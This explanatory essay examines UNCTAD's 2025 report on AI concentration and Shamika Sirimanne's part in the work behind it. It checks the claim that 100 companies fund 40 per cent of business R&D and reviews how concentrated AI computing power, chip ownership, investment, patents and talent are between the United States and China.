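# Shamika Sirimanne and UNCTAD on the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries

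## What did UNCTAD argue in 2025, and what was Shamika Sirimanne's part?

The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is the United Nations body for trade and economic development, and related finance, investment and technology. It dates from 1964 and works mainly on behalf of developing countries. According to UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 195 member states, 522 staff and a regular budget of about $84 million in 2025. It does research, hosts talks between governments and gives technical help, such as with customs and public debt. It cannot regulate companies, so it can offer mostly analysis and advice on artificial intelligence (AI).

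In April 2025, UNCTAD published its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, subtitled *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Development*. The report's central claim is that a few companies and countries hold most of what it takes to build AI, and that poorer countries may fall further behind as a result. Work on the report began under Shamika Sirimanne, an economist who directed UNCTAD's Division on Technology and Logistics until November 2024.

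The 2025 report is part of a series produced by a research section in that division. The series' stated aim is to address questions of science, technology and innovation that matter to developing countries and to reach conclusions governments can use. Its recurring subject is what UNCTAD calls frontier technologies, a group that now numbers 17 and includes AI, robotics, solar power, electric vehicles and gene editing. In the 2021 edition, UNCTAD asked whether these technologies would deepen inequality. It focused on green technology in 2023 and on AI in 2025.

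### The argument in outline

UNCTAD's argument starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that spreads into most parts of the economy, keeps improving for a long time and makes new inventions possible in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. UNCTAD points out that electricity first needed national power grids, and the internet needed fibre-optic cables across continents and ocean beds. It argues that AI needs broadband that can carry very large flows of data, people who can program, and firms willing to redesign the way they work. UNCTAD's *Overview* (2025), the short version of the report, also makes the bolder claim that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and come up with ideas by itself.

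UNCTAD also projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, or about 38 per cent a year. It projects growth of around 20 per cent a year for all 17 frontier technologies together, so AI's share of the total would rise from under 8 per cent to almost 30 per cent. These projections are rough, because UNCTAD took them from market research reports it found online. It also concedes that the 17 markets overlap, so some revenue may be counted twice. UNCTAD's argument would probably hold even if the AI market reached half the projected size, because it depends only on AI becoming valuable enough for countries without it to lose out.

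UNCTAD then turns to concentration, the share of a total held by the few largest firms or countries. It cites several measures, the best known being that 100 companies account for over 40 per cent of the research and development that businesses pay for worldwide. From these measures, UNCTAD infers that leading technology companies are "gaining control over the technology's future", and it writes that their commercial motives do not always match the public interest.

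UNCTAD then warns that the gap in AI between developed and developing countries "could widen existing inequalities" and make it harder for developing countries to catch up. This is a forecast, and the concentration that can be measured today does not guarantee it. UNCTAD also allows for the opposite outcome. Many developing countries compete on low wages, and technology that saves labour makes low wages less of an advantage. But if AI helps workers do more instead of replacing them, UNCTAD thinks it could help reverse that trend.

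UNCTAD argues that the outcome depends on policy, so governments should steer it. They should align industrial policy with science and innovation policy at home and cooperate more closely abroad, because international rules on AI are still fragmented. Rebeca Grynspan, UNCTAD's Secretary-General, writes in the foreword that technological progress drives growth but "does not on its own ensure equitable income distribution".

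Not everyone who follows this series accepts that conclusion. CUTS International's *Catching Technological Waves* (2021) summarizes a webinar on the 2021 edition, at which Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked whether the goal was to steer innovation or to promote it. He called the installation of new technology an engine of growth. If he is right, a government that concentrates on steering innovation may slow the spread of technology its citizens need. UNCTAD would presumably reply that the uneven spread of technology is the problem it set out to describe. The disagreement is partly about values, but also about the factual question of how far poor countries can benefit from technology they did not help make.

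### Building AI and using it

For that reason, the difference between AI development and AI adoption is important in the 2025 report. AI development means building models, and AI adoption means using models that others built, including adapting them to local needs. Most of the evidence on concentration concerns development, while the report's case studies from developing countries concern adoption. In these cases, farmers use AI to control pests, predict yields or irrigate more precisely, factories use it to tell when a machine needs maintenance, and health services use it to improve diagnosis or reach more patients. The practical lessons UNCTAD draws are to fit the system to existing digital infrastructure, look for new sources of data, make the system easy to use, and find partners.

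A country can therefore get a lot out of AI without having a company able to train a large model, but it has little say over what companies build or the terms on which they sell it. At the 2021 webinar, according to CUTS International's summary, Carlos Correa, executive director of the South Centre, a policy body of developing countries, worried that developing nations had become users of new technology and not developers of it. He argued that they would need to innovate themselves to see a positive impact. UNCTAD wants countries to both adopt and develop AI, and sorts them by their capacity for each.

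That capacity, in UNCTAD's account, comes down to infrastructure, data and skills, which it calls the three leverage points. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) has a plain explanation of each:

- Infrastructure is fast, reliable internet and the computing power to store and process large amounts of information.
- Data means access to varied, good-quality datasets, so that developers can train systems that work well and fairly.
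- Skills are the digital and problem-solving abilities that schools and universities have to teach.

The word "leverage" reflects UNCTAD's view that progress in the three can set off "transformational cascades", with gains in one making gains in the others more useful. A data centre is of little use without people who can use it, for example, and trained people tend to leave if they have nothing to work with. UNCTAD uses the same three headings to assess how well prepared countries are, to sort examples of national policy, and to organise its ideas for international cooperation. Its indicators include the number of cloud services in a country, the traffic through internet exchange points (where networks pass data to one another) and the number of developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Some of these are rough proxies, since a country may have millions of GitHub users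 but very few people who can train a large model.

The cost of the leverage points also depends greatly on whether a country wants to use AI or build it. In UNCTAD's 2026 statement *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, the speaker told delegates that training advanced systems takes heavy investment in computing, energy and specialised talent, which countries still fighting hunger, malaria and tuberculosis cannot afford. For now, adopting AI looks like the realistic aim for such countries, whatever the case for building it.

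### Who made the 2025 report

Two UNCTAD economists, Wai Kit (Jackie) Si Tou and Antonio Vezzani, prepared the report. Angel González Sanz, who heads the branch for technology, innovation and knowledge development, supervised them. UNCTAD says in the acknowledgements that the work started under Sirimanne's guidance as director, though it misspells her name as "Sirimane". Grynspan signed the foreword. Kenny Shui and Alex Mak of Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank, supplied what UNCTAD calls substantive inputs. UNCTAD also consulted outside experts, including people from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the World Intellectual Property Organization and Microsoft.

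Sirimanne left the director's post five months before the report came out. UNCTAD (2016) announced her appointment on 7 June 2016, and UNCTAD's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists her as director until 5 November 2024. González Sanz and Torbjörn Fredriksson then took turns as officer-in-charge, and the annual report for 2025 still lists that arrangement. In June 2025, UNCTAD held a short course on the report for diplomats in Geneva. The programme, UNCTAD's *The Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), lists González Sanz as giving the welcome and Vezzani and Si Tou as presenting the findings. These sources support only the claim that Sirimanne led the division when the work began and that others wrote the text, so its wording should be attributed to UNCTAD rather than to her. She appears to have later become Senior Adviser to UNCTAD's Secretary-General, the title Arab News gives her in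 an undated author note.

Sirimanne is Sri Lankan-Canadian, with a background in development economics and a doctorate in economics. She worked for the Canadian Department of Finance and the World Bank before leading the economic policy team at the UN's commission for Africa. She then ran the division for information technology and disaster risk at the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, where her work included leading a regional programme for broadband connections. She came to UNCTAD from that post. According to UNCTAD's *Division on Technology and Logistics*, the division she took over covers technology policy, trade logistics and training, and runs ASYCUDA, a customs programme that is the organisation's largest technical cooperation project.

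It also hosts the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments discuss technology policy. As director, Sirimanne headed the Commission's secretariat, which gave her a platform beyond UNCTAD's own publications. She used it early on. In *Introducing the Report of the Secretary-General on Science, Technology and Innovation*, her October 2017 remarks to the UN General Assembly, Sirimanne (2017) called science, technology and innovation "a catalyst for sustainable development" and said they can move developing countries towards inclusive growth if countries use them well.

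### What Sirimanne has said about technology gaps

Little is on record from Sirimanne about the concentration of AI in particular. Her public remarks mostly concern frontier technologies as a group, or green technology. Her sharpest remarks, made at a webinar on the 2021 edition on 8 April 2021, survive only in a paraphrase by the organiser, CUTS International, which is a safer guide to her general position than to how strongly she put it. According to CUTS, she said that no developing nation was prepared for the consequences of technological change. She also said that the private sector, if left to itself, would use technology only to raise the sales of big companies such as Amazon and Apple, and that such companies could not be trusted to develop ethics. She called for pressure from civil society, which might push AI towards uses like tracking human trafficking. That year she also opened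 a UN side event on the same edition (United Nations, 2021).

UNCTAD's slides for the *Technology and Innovation Report 2021* (2021) were more specific about AI than those reported remarks. UNCTAD reasoned that the winners would depend on the data AI learned from. If AI learned mainly from data that users generate, the United States and China would benefit most, because their digital platforms collect so much of it. If it learned from sensors and connected machines, strong manufacturing economies such as the European Union, Japan and the Republic of Korea would gain. If computers learned more as people do, this would still require resources that developed countries are more likely to have. China is the only developing country that UNCTAD named as a winner in any of the three scenarios.

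The 2023 edition was about green technology, and Sirimanne's tone at its launch was more hopeful. "There is enormous potential for developing countries to benefit from green frontier technologies," she said (Global Issues, *Embrace green tech revolution or risk falling behind, new UN report warns*, 2023). Computer Weekly quoted the same phrase from her press conference. UN News (2023) quoted her as saying that these countries need "agency and urgency" in finding the right policies.

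Two weeks later she signed an article of her own, which comes closest to the 2025 argument. In *Developing countries cannot afford to miss out on the green tech revolution*, Sirimanne (2023) wrote that developing countries other than China "hardly feature in the list of top suppliers of frontier technologies". She said that American and Chinese companies, together with some from a handful of other rich countries, make up most of that list, and that the United States and China also dominate patents and publications. She argued that this matters because countries that adopt a technology early "can rapidly move ahead and create lasting advantages", while those that miss the early stages face gaps that are hard to close. As evidence she cited exports of green technology, which rose between 2018 and 2021 from $57 billion to $75 billion for developing countries and from $60 billion to $156 billion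 for developed ones. She wanted active governments and international support, including trade rules that let countries protect young industries.

The article is about catching up in solar power and electric vehicles, where many developing countries have sun, wind and existing industry to build on. Like the 2025 report, it notes that there are only a few suppliers, warns of lasting gaps and calls on governments to act, but it can't easily be read as a statement on who controls AI.

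### How the argument reached the press

UNCTAD's press release, *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, quotes Grynspan and does not mention Sirimanne. It is also a little blunter than the report. In the report, UNCTAD compares the stock market value of Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft with Africa's yearly output, and explains in a footnote that the comparison is only illustrative because a company's value is a stock and national output is a flow. The press release repeats the comparison without the footnote. It also puts the 100-company figure, which covers research in every industry, straight after a sentence about access to AI infrastructure and expertise, so readers could easily take it for a figure about AI.

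News outlets mostly repeated this with little change. The UN's news story, which UN Geneva carried in April 2025, set out the three leverage points and the call for international cooperation, and Scoop's *AI's $4.8 Trillion Future* ran the same text in New Zealand. Sharon Atieno's *Artificial Intelligence*, written for Science Africa, stayed close to the press release and introduced the 100 firms with the words "Of concern". *UN report says AI could affect 40% of jobs*, in the audiovisual trade publication Inavate, led with employment and reproduced the passage on the 100 firms nearly word for word. This coverage made the 100-firm figure familiar, but none of these outlets appears to have checked it.

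Even UNCTAD has described the 100 companies in more than one way. In the press release they are "mainly in the US and China". In a speech opening a round table on AI on 21 October 2025, Grynspan placed them "mostly in developed countries" (UNCTAD, 2025), a group that excludes China in UNCTAD's classification. Both descriptions can be true if enough of the companies are American, but they give different impressions of where the money is.

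## Do 100 companies pay for 40 per cent of the world's business research?

The top 100 companies pay for about 40 per cent of the research and development (R&D) that businesses fund worldwide, but that figure covers medicines, cars and every other industry as well as AI. UNCTAD took it from the 2023 edition of the EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard, the European Commission's yearly ranking of the companies that spend most on R&D. That edition ranks 2,500 companies by their spending in 2022. Together they spent about €1,250 billion, ranging from €37 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, to €53 million at the company in last place.

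### How the Commission counts

The Commission's Joint Research Centre produces the Scoreboard, and a data company, Bureau van Dijk, collects the figures from annual reports. *The 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Confraria and colleagues, 2023) counts the R&D that a company funds with its own money, including work it commissions from universities, but not research that governments or other customers pay it to do. The figures come from the accounts of the whole corporate group, so a subsidiary's research normally counts as its parent's.

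All of a group's spending is then attributed to the country where the parent has its registered office. If a US company runs a laboratory in India, the money it spends there counts as American. This method suits UNCTAD's purpose fairly well, since UNCTAD is concerned with who controls the research, but it is a poor guide to where researchers work. It can also mislead when a company registers somewhere for tax reasons and does little research there.

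The ranking omits companies that do not disclose their R&D spending, and disclosure rules differ between countries. US companies often count the engineering cost of improving existing products as R&D. The Commission can remove this cost only if companies report it separately, so the US figures may be somewhat too high. The Commission also converts all spending into euros at year-end exchange rates. During 2022 the dollar rose against the euro and the yen fell, which made US companies' spending look larger and Japanese companies' spending look smaller.

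### Checking the sum

UNCTAD words the claim in two ways. At the start of its first chapter, it says that 100 companies account for "over 40 per cent" of all business-funded R&D worldwide. A few pages later, it says that 2,500 companies carried out more than 80 per cent of such R&D in 2022, and that "40 per cent of such investment was by only 100 companies". This second figure could be a share of all business-funded R&D worldwide or only of the R&D by the 2,500 companies.

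Only the first reading fits the figures. According to Nindl and colleagues, the top 50 companies spent €488.6 billion, 39 per cent of the total for the 2,500, so the top 100 must have had a good deal more than 39 per cent.

Testing the claim as a share of all business research requires a world total. The Joint Research Centre's *Industrial R&D investment hits record figures* (2023), an infographic on the same edition, gives the 2,500 companies' share of the world's business-funded R&D as about 86 per cent. Those companies spent €1,250 billion, so the world total is about €1,453 billion. Forty per cent of that is about €581 billion, or 46.5 per cent of what the 2,500 companies spent. UNCTAD's claim therefore holds if the top 100 spent at least €581 billion.

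The top 100 companies spent about €630 billion, or about half of what the 2,500 companies spent. Nindl and colleagues report that the top 50 spent an average of €9.8 billion each, 55 per cent more than the average for the top 100, which was therefore about €6.3 billion. Two of their other figures give nearly the same result. The top 500 accounted for almost 80 per cent of the total, or about €2 billion each, and the top 100 averaged 3.2 times that.

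The world total is less certain. Nindl and colleagues put the 2,500 companies' share of it at about 80 per cent, not 86, while the Joint Research Centre's catalogue record for *The 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2023) has "over three quarters". The result changes as follows, if the top 100 spent €630 billion:

| Share of world business research covered by the 2,500 | Implied world total | Share paid for by the top 100 |
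|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent (catalogue record, "over three quarters") | €1,666 billion | 38 per cent |
| 80 per cent (full report) | €1,562 billion | 40 per cent |
| 86 per cent (infographic) | €1,453 billion | 43 per cent |

"Over three quarters" is a minimum, so 38 per cent is the lowest of these results that makes sense. "About 40 per cent" is a sound summary, and UNCTAD's "over 40 per cent" is probably right too.

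The Joint Research Centre itself mixed up the two totals. Its infographic gives the top ten companies' share of the world's business-funded R&D as 17.7 per cent, but in the full report that figure is their share of what the 2,500 companies spent. Their share of the world total would be about 15 per cent.

### How much of it is AI?

The Scoreboard has no separate figure for spending on AI. The nearest thing is UNCTAD's breakdown of the top 100's spending by industry, which also shows how much changed in ten years:

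| Industry | Share of the top 100's spending, 2012 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer services | 9 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Pharmaceuticals and biotechnology | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Technology hardware and equipment | 17 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Cars and parts | 19 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Electronic and electrical equipment | 8 per cent | 5 per cent |

Software and technology hardware companies accounted for 44 per cent of the top 100's spending in 2022. If the top 100 pay for 40 per cent of the world's business research, these companies pay for roughly 18 per cent. That figure is a rough guide, but it is a better starting point for an argument about AI than the 40 per cent that UNCTAD's press release placed beside its remarks on AI infrastructure.

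Much of that 18 per cent has little to do with AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, raised its R&D spending by €8.4 billion in 2022, more than any other company. Nindl and colleagues link the increase to Meta's belief in the metaverse, an immersive version of the internet, for which it was developing headsets and other hardware as well as AI. But the 18 per cent also leaves out AI research by carmakers, drug companies and smaller firms.

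The 2023 Scoreboard has a chapter on AI, by Giuditta de Prato and Elisa Calza of the Joint Research Centre, but it counts organisations and activities instead of money. They searched patents, journal articles and company descriptions from 2009 to 2022 for terms related to AI. They found more than 110,000 organisations with at least one such activity, including 105,374 firms. Only 2,170 of those firms matched companies in the Scoreboard. Of these, 42 per cent were manufacturers and 28 per cent were in information and communication.

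This method counts a firm with one AI patent as a participant, just as it counts Google. The total therefore shows how many organisations have taken some part in AI, not how much each can do, and can make AI look much less concentrated than UNCTAD suggests. The period also ends in 2022, before most of the boom in generative AI.

The companies with the most AI patents also differ from those with the largest research budgets. IBM came first, with almost 9,000 AI patents over the period, though it was not among the ten biggest research spenders in 2022. Half of the top 20 patent holders were Chinese. De Prato and Calza warn against reading too much into this, because the Chinese government subsidises patent applications and many of the patents apply only in China.

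Their country figures also depend on what they count. China had 38 per cent of the organisations, the United States 20 per cent and the European Union 11 per cent. Among firms that sell AI products or services or do other AI business, the United States led with 34 per cent and the European Union came second with 19 per cent.

### Are the companies mostly in the United States and China?

US and Chinese companies accounted for 62 per cent of the top 100 companies' research spending in 2022. The US share was 49 per cent, up from 39 per cent in 2012, and the Chinese share was 13 per cent, up from 2 per cent.

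UNCTAD treats these shares as if they were shares of companies. It writes that around half of the hundred companies have their headquarters in the United States and around 13 per cent in China, but the chart it refers to measures spending. The two can differ, because a few very large spenders can raise a country's share of spending without adding many companies to the list. Nindl and colleagues count 23 US companies in the top 50 and either four or five Chinese ones (their report gives both numbers), which together make up a little over half.

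Grynspan's description of the companies as "mostly in developed countries" is also correct. According to UNCTAD, China is the only developing country with a company in the top 100. That claim depends on how one classifies Taiwan, whose largest chipmaker, TSMC, is in the Scoreboard's top 50. The Scoreboard lists Taiwan separately from China. UNCTAD calls it a province of China but leaves it out of China's statistics.

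As the US and Chinese shares of the top 100's spending grew over the decade, Japan's fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. Germany's barely changed, going from 11 to 12 per cent. The rich countries as a group therefore lost share to China, while the United States gained share within the group.

China's position is stronger further down the ranking. Among all 2,500 companies, it had 17.8 per cent of the spending in 2022, just ahead of the European Union's 17.5 per cent, while the United States had 42.1 per cent. China had 679 companies on the list, but only about one in eight of them ranked in the top 500, compared with about one in five of the US companies. In 2023 the European Union regained second place with 18.7 per cent to China's 17.1 per cent, according to EUbusiness' *EU companies top US, China in R&D investment growth* (2024). The US share was almost unchanged at 42.3 per cent.

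### Old concentration, new leaders

The top 100 companies had a large share of business research well before the present AI boom. According to *The 2017 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2017), the top 50 accounted for 40 per cent of the spending by companies on the list and the top 100 for 53 per cent. The figures for 2022 are 39 per cent and about 50 per cent. By this measure, concentration did not rise between the two editions and may have fallen slightly.

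The companies at the top also tend to stay there. Between 2011 and 2022, companies in the top 50 spent an average of about ten of the twelve years in that group, while those in the bottom fifth of the ranking spent an average of three and a half years in theirs. Only one company entered the top 50 in 2022, when the US chip designer Advanced Micro Devices replaced Denso, a Japanese maker of car parts.

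The ranking of companies and the mix of industries changed. Volkswagen had the largest research budget in the 2017 edition, for the fourth year running. By 2022 it was sixth, and Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple held the first four places. According to WIPO's *R&D spending by the top 2,500 R&D spenders crossed the €1.3 trillion mark in 2022*, Alphabet and Meta accounted for 75 per cent of that year's increase in research spending in software and computer services. Among the top 50 companies, US firms accounted for 80 per cent of research spending on software and related services in 2022, and Chinese firms for 11 per cent.

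I think the rise of software therefore supports UNCTAD's argument better than the 100-company figure does. The top 100 would have had a similar share when carmakers and drug companies led the ranking, so the figure cannot show that AI has made research more concentrated. Software's growth from 9 to 24 per cent of the top 100's spending does at least show money moving towards the kind of company that builds AI.

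That shift appears to have continued. The latest edition, the European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard*, covers 2024 spending by 2,000 companies. They spent €1,446 billion, 6.3 per cent more than the year before. Software made up 24.9 per cent of the total, compared with 20.8 per cent for the 2,500 companies in 2022. Science|Business reported that US companies raised their spending by 7.8 per cent, Chinese companies by 5.2 per cent and EU companies by 2.9 per cent.

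The European Commission now describes global R&D spending as increasingly concentrated, and attributes this largely to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Earlier editions of its report described concentration as high but steady. The new description fits UNCTAD's concern better than the older figures do, because all five companies are American and invest heavily in AI.

The editions are hard to compare because they may treat Amazon differently. Amazon is missing from the top ten in the 2023 edition, but R&D World, a trade publication, ranks it first for 2023 with $85.6 billion, nearly twice Alphabet's figure. That sum covers "technology and infrastructure", a broader category than R&D. The 2023 edition probably left Amazon out because the company did not report R&D separately. If the 2025 edition counts Amazon as a software company, that could explain the whole rise in software's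 share since 2022, about €60 billion. The Commission's finding of rising concentration is more reliable if it also added Amazon to the earlier years. Including Amazon in 2022 would probably also have raised the top 100's share of world business research, putting it more clearly above 40 per cent.

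## How concentrated are AI computing power, investment, patents and talent?

AI computing power is more concentrated than company research spending, and more concentrated than UNCTAD's figure suggests. Roughly 70 to 75 per cent is in the United States and 10 to 15 per cent in China. Investment is about as concentrated. Patents, papers and researchers look more evenly spread, but the counts are cruder. Newer evidence mostly strengthens UNCTAD's case that hardware is concentrated, but weakens the idea that only the owners of the most hardware can build a good model.

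### Computing power by country

UNCTAD measured computing power with the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. In the June 2024 edition, the United States had about a third of the 500 machines and more than half of their combined performance. China came second with 80 machines, which together had less than a tenth of the US performance.

The TOP500 is a weak guide to AI computing power. Entry is voluntary, and the companies that run the largest AI data centres mostly don't enter their machines. Chinese operators have also largely stopped entering their newest ones. The ranking is based on how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations using very precise numbers, which suits weather forecasting and physics. AI training needs much less precision, so a chip designed for AI can do poorly on this test.

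Better counts of computing capacity are now available. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses public information on more than 500 systems built for AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, includes an estimate of where AI chips have ended up since 2022, based on customs records. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds up the power capacity of data centres of every kind.

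| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the TOP500 supercomputers, June 2024 | over 50 per cent | around 5 per cent or less |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | about 75 per cent | 15 per cent |
| AI computing power delivered since 2022 | 72 per cent | about 10 per cent |
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | about 50 per cent | about 22 per cent |

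The TOP500 understated both countries' share of AI computing power. It overstated the share of countries such as Japan and Germany, which have strong public supercomputers but very few of the machines built for AI.

The last row comes from regional totals: 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and 2 in Latin America. Much of that capacity runs websites, banks and other ordinary services. The Chinese figure is also uncertain, since Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

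The count of AI supercomputers is also incomplete. Epoch AI's data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous web page. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in those data as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This estimate shows more directly than any of UNCTAD's measures how few firms hold the means to build AI. The top 100 companies' share of research spending, by contrast, has been flat for years.

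The 71 per cent is based on who owns the computing power, while the 72 per cent that has gone to the United States is based on where it is located. The two differ because US companies have many data centres abroad and smaller firms own some of the chips in the United States.

The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so two of the leading AI developers barely appear in its count. Google's total includes chips that it rents out or uses for search and advertising.

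Governments outside the United States are trying to build up their own capacity. Projects they support accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though companies appear to own most of the hardware.

The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that, up to the end of 2025, these were equivalent to 660,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip it uses as a unit), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. China's true share is therefore probably larger than declared sales suggest, though still far below the US share.

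### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap is widest at the largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

They estimated Horinger's capacity by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images, because the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can draw. They excluded one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI chips. That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the racks, allowing four months between sale and installation.

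They estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent. Horinger is a fair comparison because Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Horinger is now about as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024, when a Google site held the record with around 80,000 H100 equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Horinger is growing more slowly, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

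One news report is hard to reconcile with this ranking. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a claim that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. At full power, such a site would be several times the size of Horinger. But Z.ai had switched on only part of it, and a site with that much power may still be short of chips.

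Chips are China's main constraint. Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). In September, Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, other countries cannot count on Huawei as an alternative to Nvidia.

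### Investment and market values

UNCTAD took its investment figures from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67 billion in the United States, 70 per cent of the world total, and $7.8 billion in China. India was tenth with $1.4 billion, and no other developing country had a significant amount. According to the 2025 AI Index, private investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. US investment went from less than nine times China's to nearly twelve times in a year.

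These sums cover investment in privately held companies. They exclude what Google, Meta or Alibaba spend from their own profits, which is how the largest companies pay for much of their hardware. They also exclude government money. Leaving it out probably makes China look weaker than it is, because the Chinese state supports many technology firms.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is close to the ratio for investment.

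UNCTAD also points to stock market values. At the end of 2024, eight of the ten most valuable listed companies were American, and the other two were Saudi Aramco and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth over $3 trillion, a figure UNCTAD compares with Africa's output as an illustration.

Market value is a poor measure of control over AI. It reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make, and most of Apple's come from phones and related services. It can also change quickly. Nvidia's value more than tripled in 2023 and nearly tripled again in 2024, which reflected investors' hopes more than any change in who could build AI.

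### Patents and papers

UNCTAD counted more than 713,000 scientific articles and 338,000 patents on AI from 2000 to 2023. China and the United States accounted for about a third of the articles and 60 per cent of the patents.

UNCTAD identified AI articles and patents by searching two databases for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in titles and abstracts, as well as in the authors' keywords for articles and the legal claims for patents. This search is easy to repeat, but it can miss an important paper on neural networks that uses neither term. It can also pick up research on avian influenza, which scientists often shorten to AI, or a patent for a household appliance that mentions AI in passing. Some of the sharp rise that UNCTAD reports since 2020 may come from inventors using a fashionable term more often.

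Patent counts also don't measure how good an invention is or whether anyone uses it. De Prato and Calza's warning about subsidised and China-only patents applies here too. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter and a fairly weak source, reports that under 10 per cent of Chinese applications are filed abroad and that US patents receive more citations. An inventor who expects to sell a product worldwide would normally seek protection in other countries. Patent counts also omit the many valuable training methods that companies keep secret.

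Another of UNCTAD's tables suggests that China has a large share of AI patents largely because it has many patents in frontier technologies generally. UNCTAD divided each country's share of patents in one technology by its share across all 17 frontier technologies. A result above 1 means that the country specialises in that technology. For AI, China scored 0.8, the United States 1.2 and India 1.7, though India has far fewer patents than the other two.

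### Where researchers come from and where they work

About half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, 18 per cent from the United States and 12 per cent from Europe, according to UNCTAD. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the source of these figures, the US think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference and took the country of their first degree as their origin.

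The United States leads when these researchers are counted by workplace instead of origin. In MacroPolo's data for 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. UNCTAD gives only the figures by origin, which show how many talented people Chinese universities educate. Workplace matters more for who controls AI, because a graduate of a Chinese university who works at Google is building Google's models. The US lead has shrunk since 2019, when 59 per cent worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China.

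A more recent count by The Economist, which MUFG reproduces, also groups people by where they work, and China and the United States lead. Counts based on conference papers probably miss some of the most important people, because AI companies now publish less of their work.

### What it costs to build a leading model

UNCTAD attributes the small number of organisations at the frontier of AI partly to rising costs. It cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, or about a thousandfold over eight years. The estimate covers energy and a share of chip prices. UNCTAD concludes that only the best-funded organisations can afford to train such models, and that smaller firms will have to adapt existing ones.

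That estimate is the cost of being first to reach a given level of capability. Matching what the leaders could do a year or two ago costs less, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, which they call algorithmic progress.

In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any model known at the time had taken. By a rough calculation, Horinger could perform that many in three to six weeks at a third of its peak speed, depending on the precision of the numbers, and 20,000 to 40,000 H100s could do it in three months. Hardly any university has that much computing power, and neither do most developing countries, but a large company or a rich government could rent it.

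The calculation covers only one successful training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, many earlier experiments, and the computing power to serve users afterwards. Algorithmic progress lowers the cost of entry most for developers that already have skilled researchers, who are also concentrated in the United States and China.

### Do open-weight models widen the group?

Chinese companies have built strong models with far less hardware than their US rivals. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and adapt their trained parameters. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent examples and say China is at the frontier of the field.

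According to *US vs China*, which cites the AI Index for 2026, the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models has fallen to 2.7 percentage points, from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. This figure probably understates the gap, because it is based on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and such votes are a poor measure of performance on long or difficult tasks. The best open-weight models still appear to be some months behind the best US models, which are closed.

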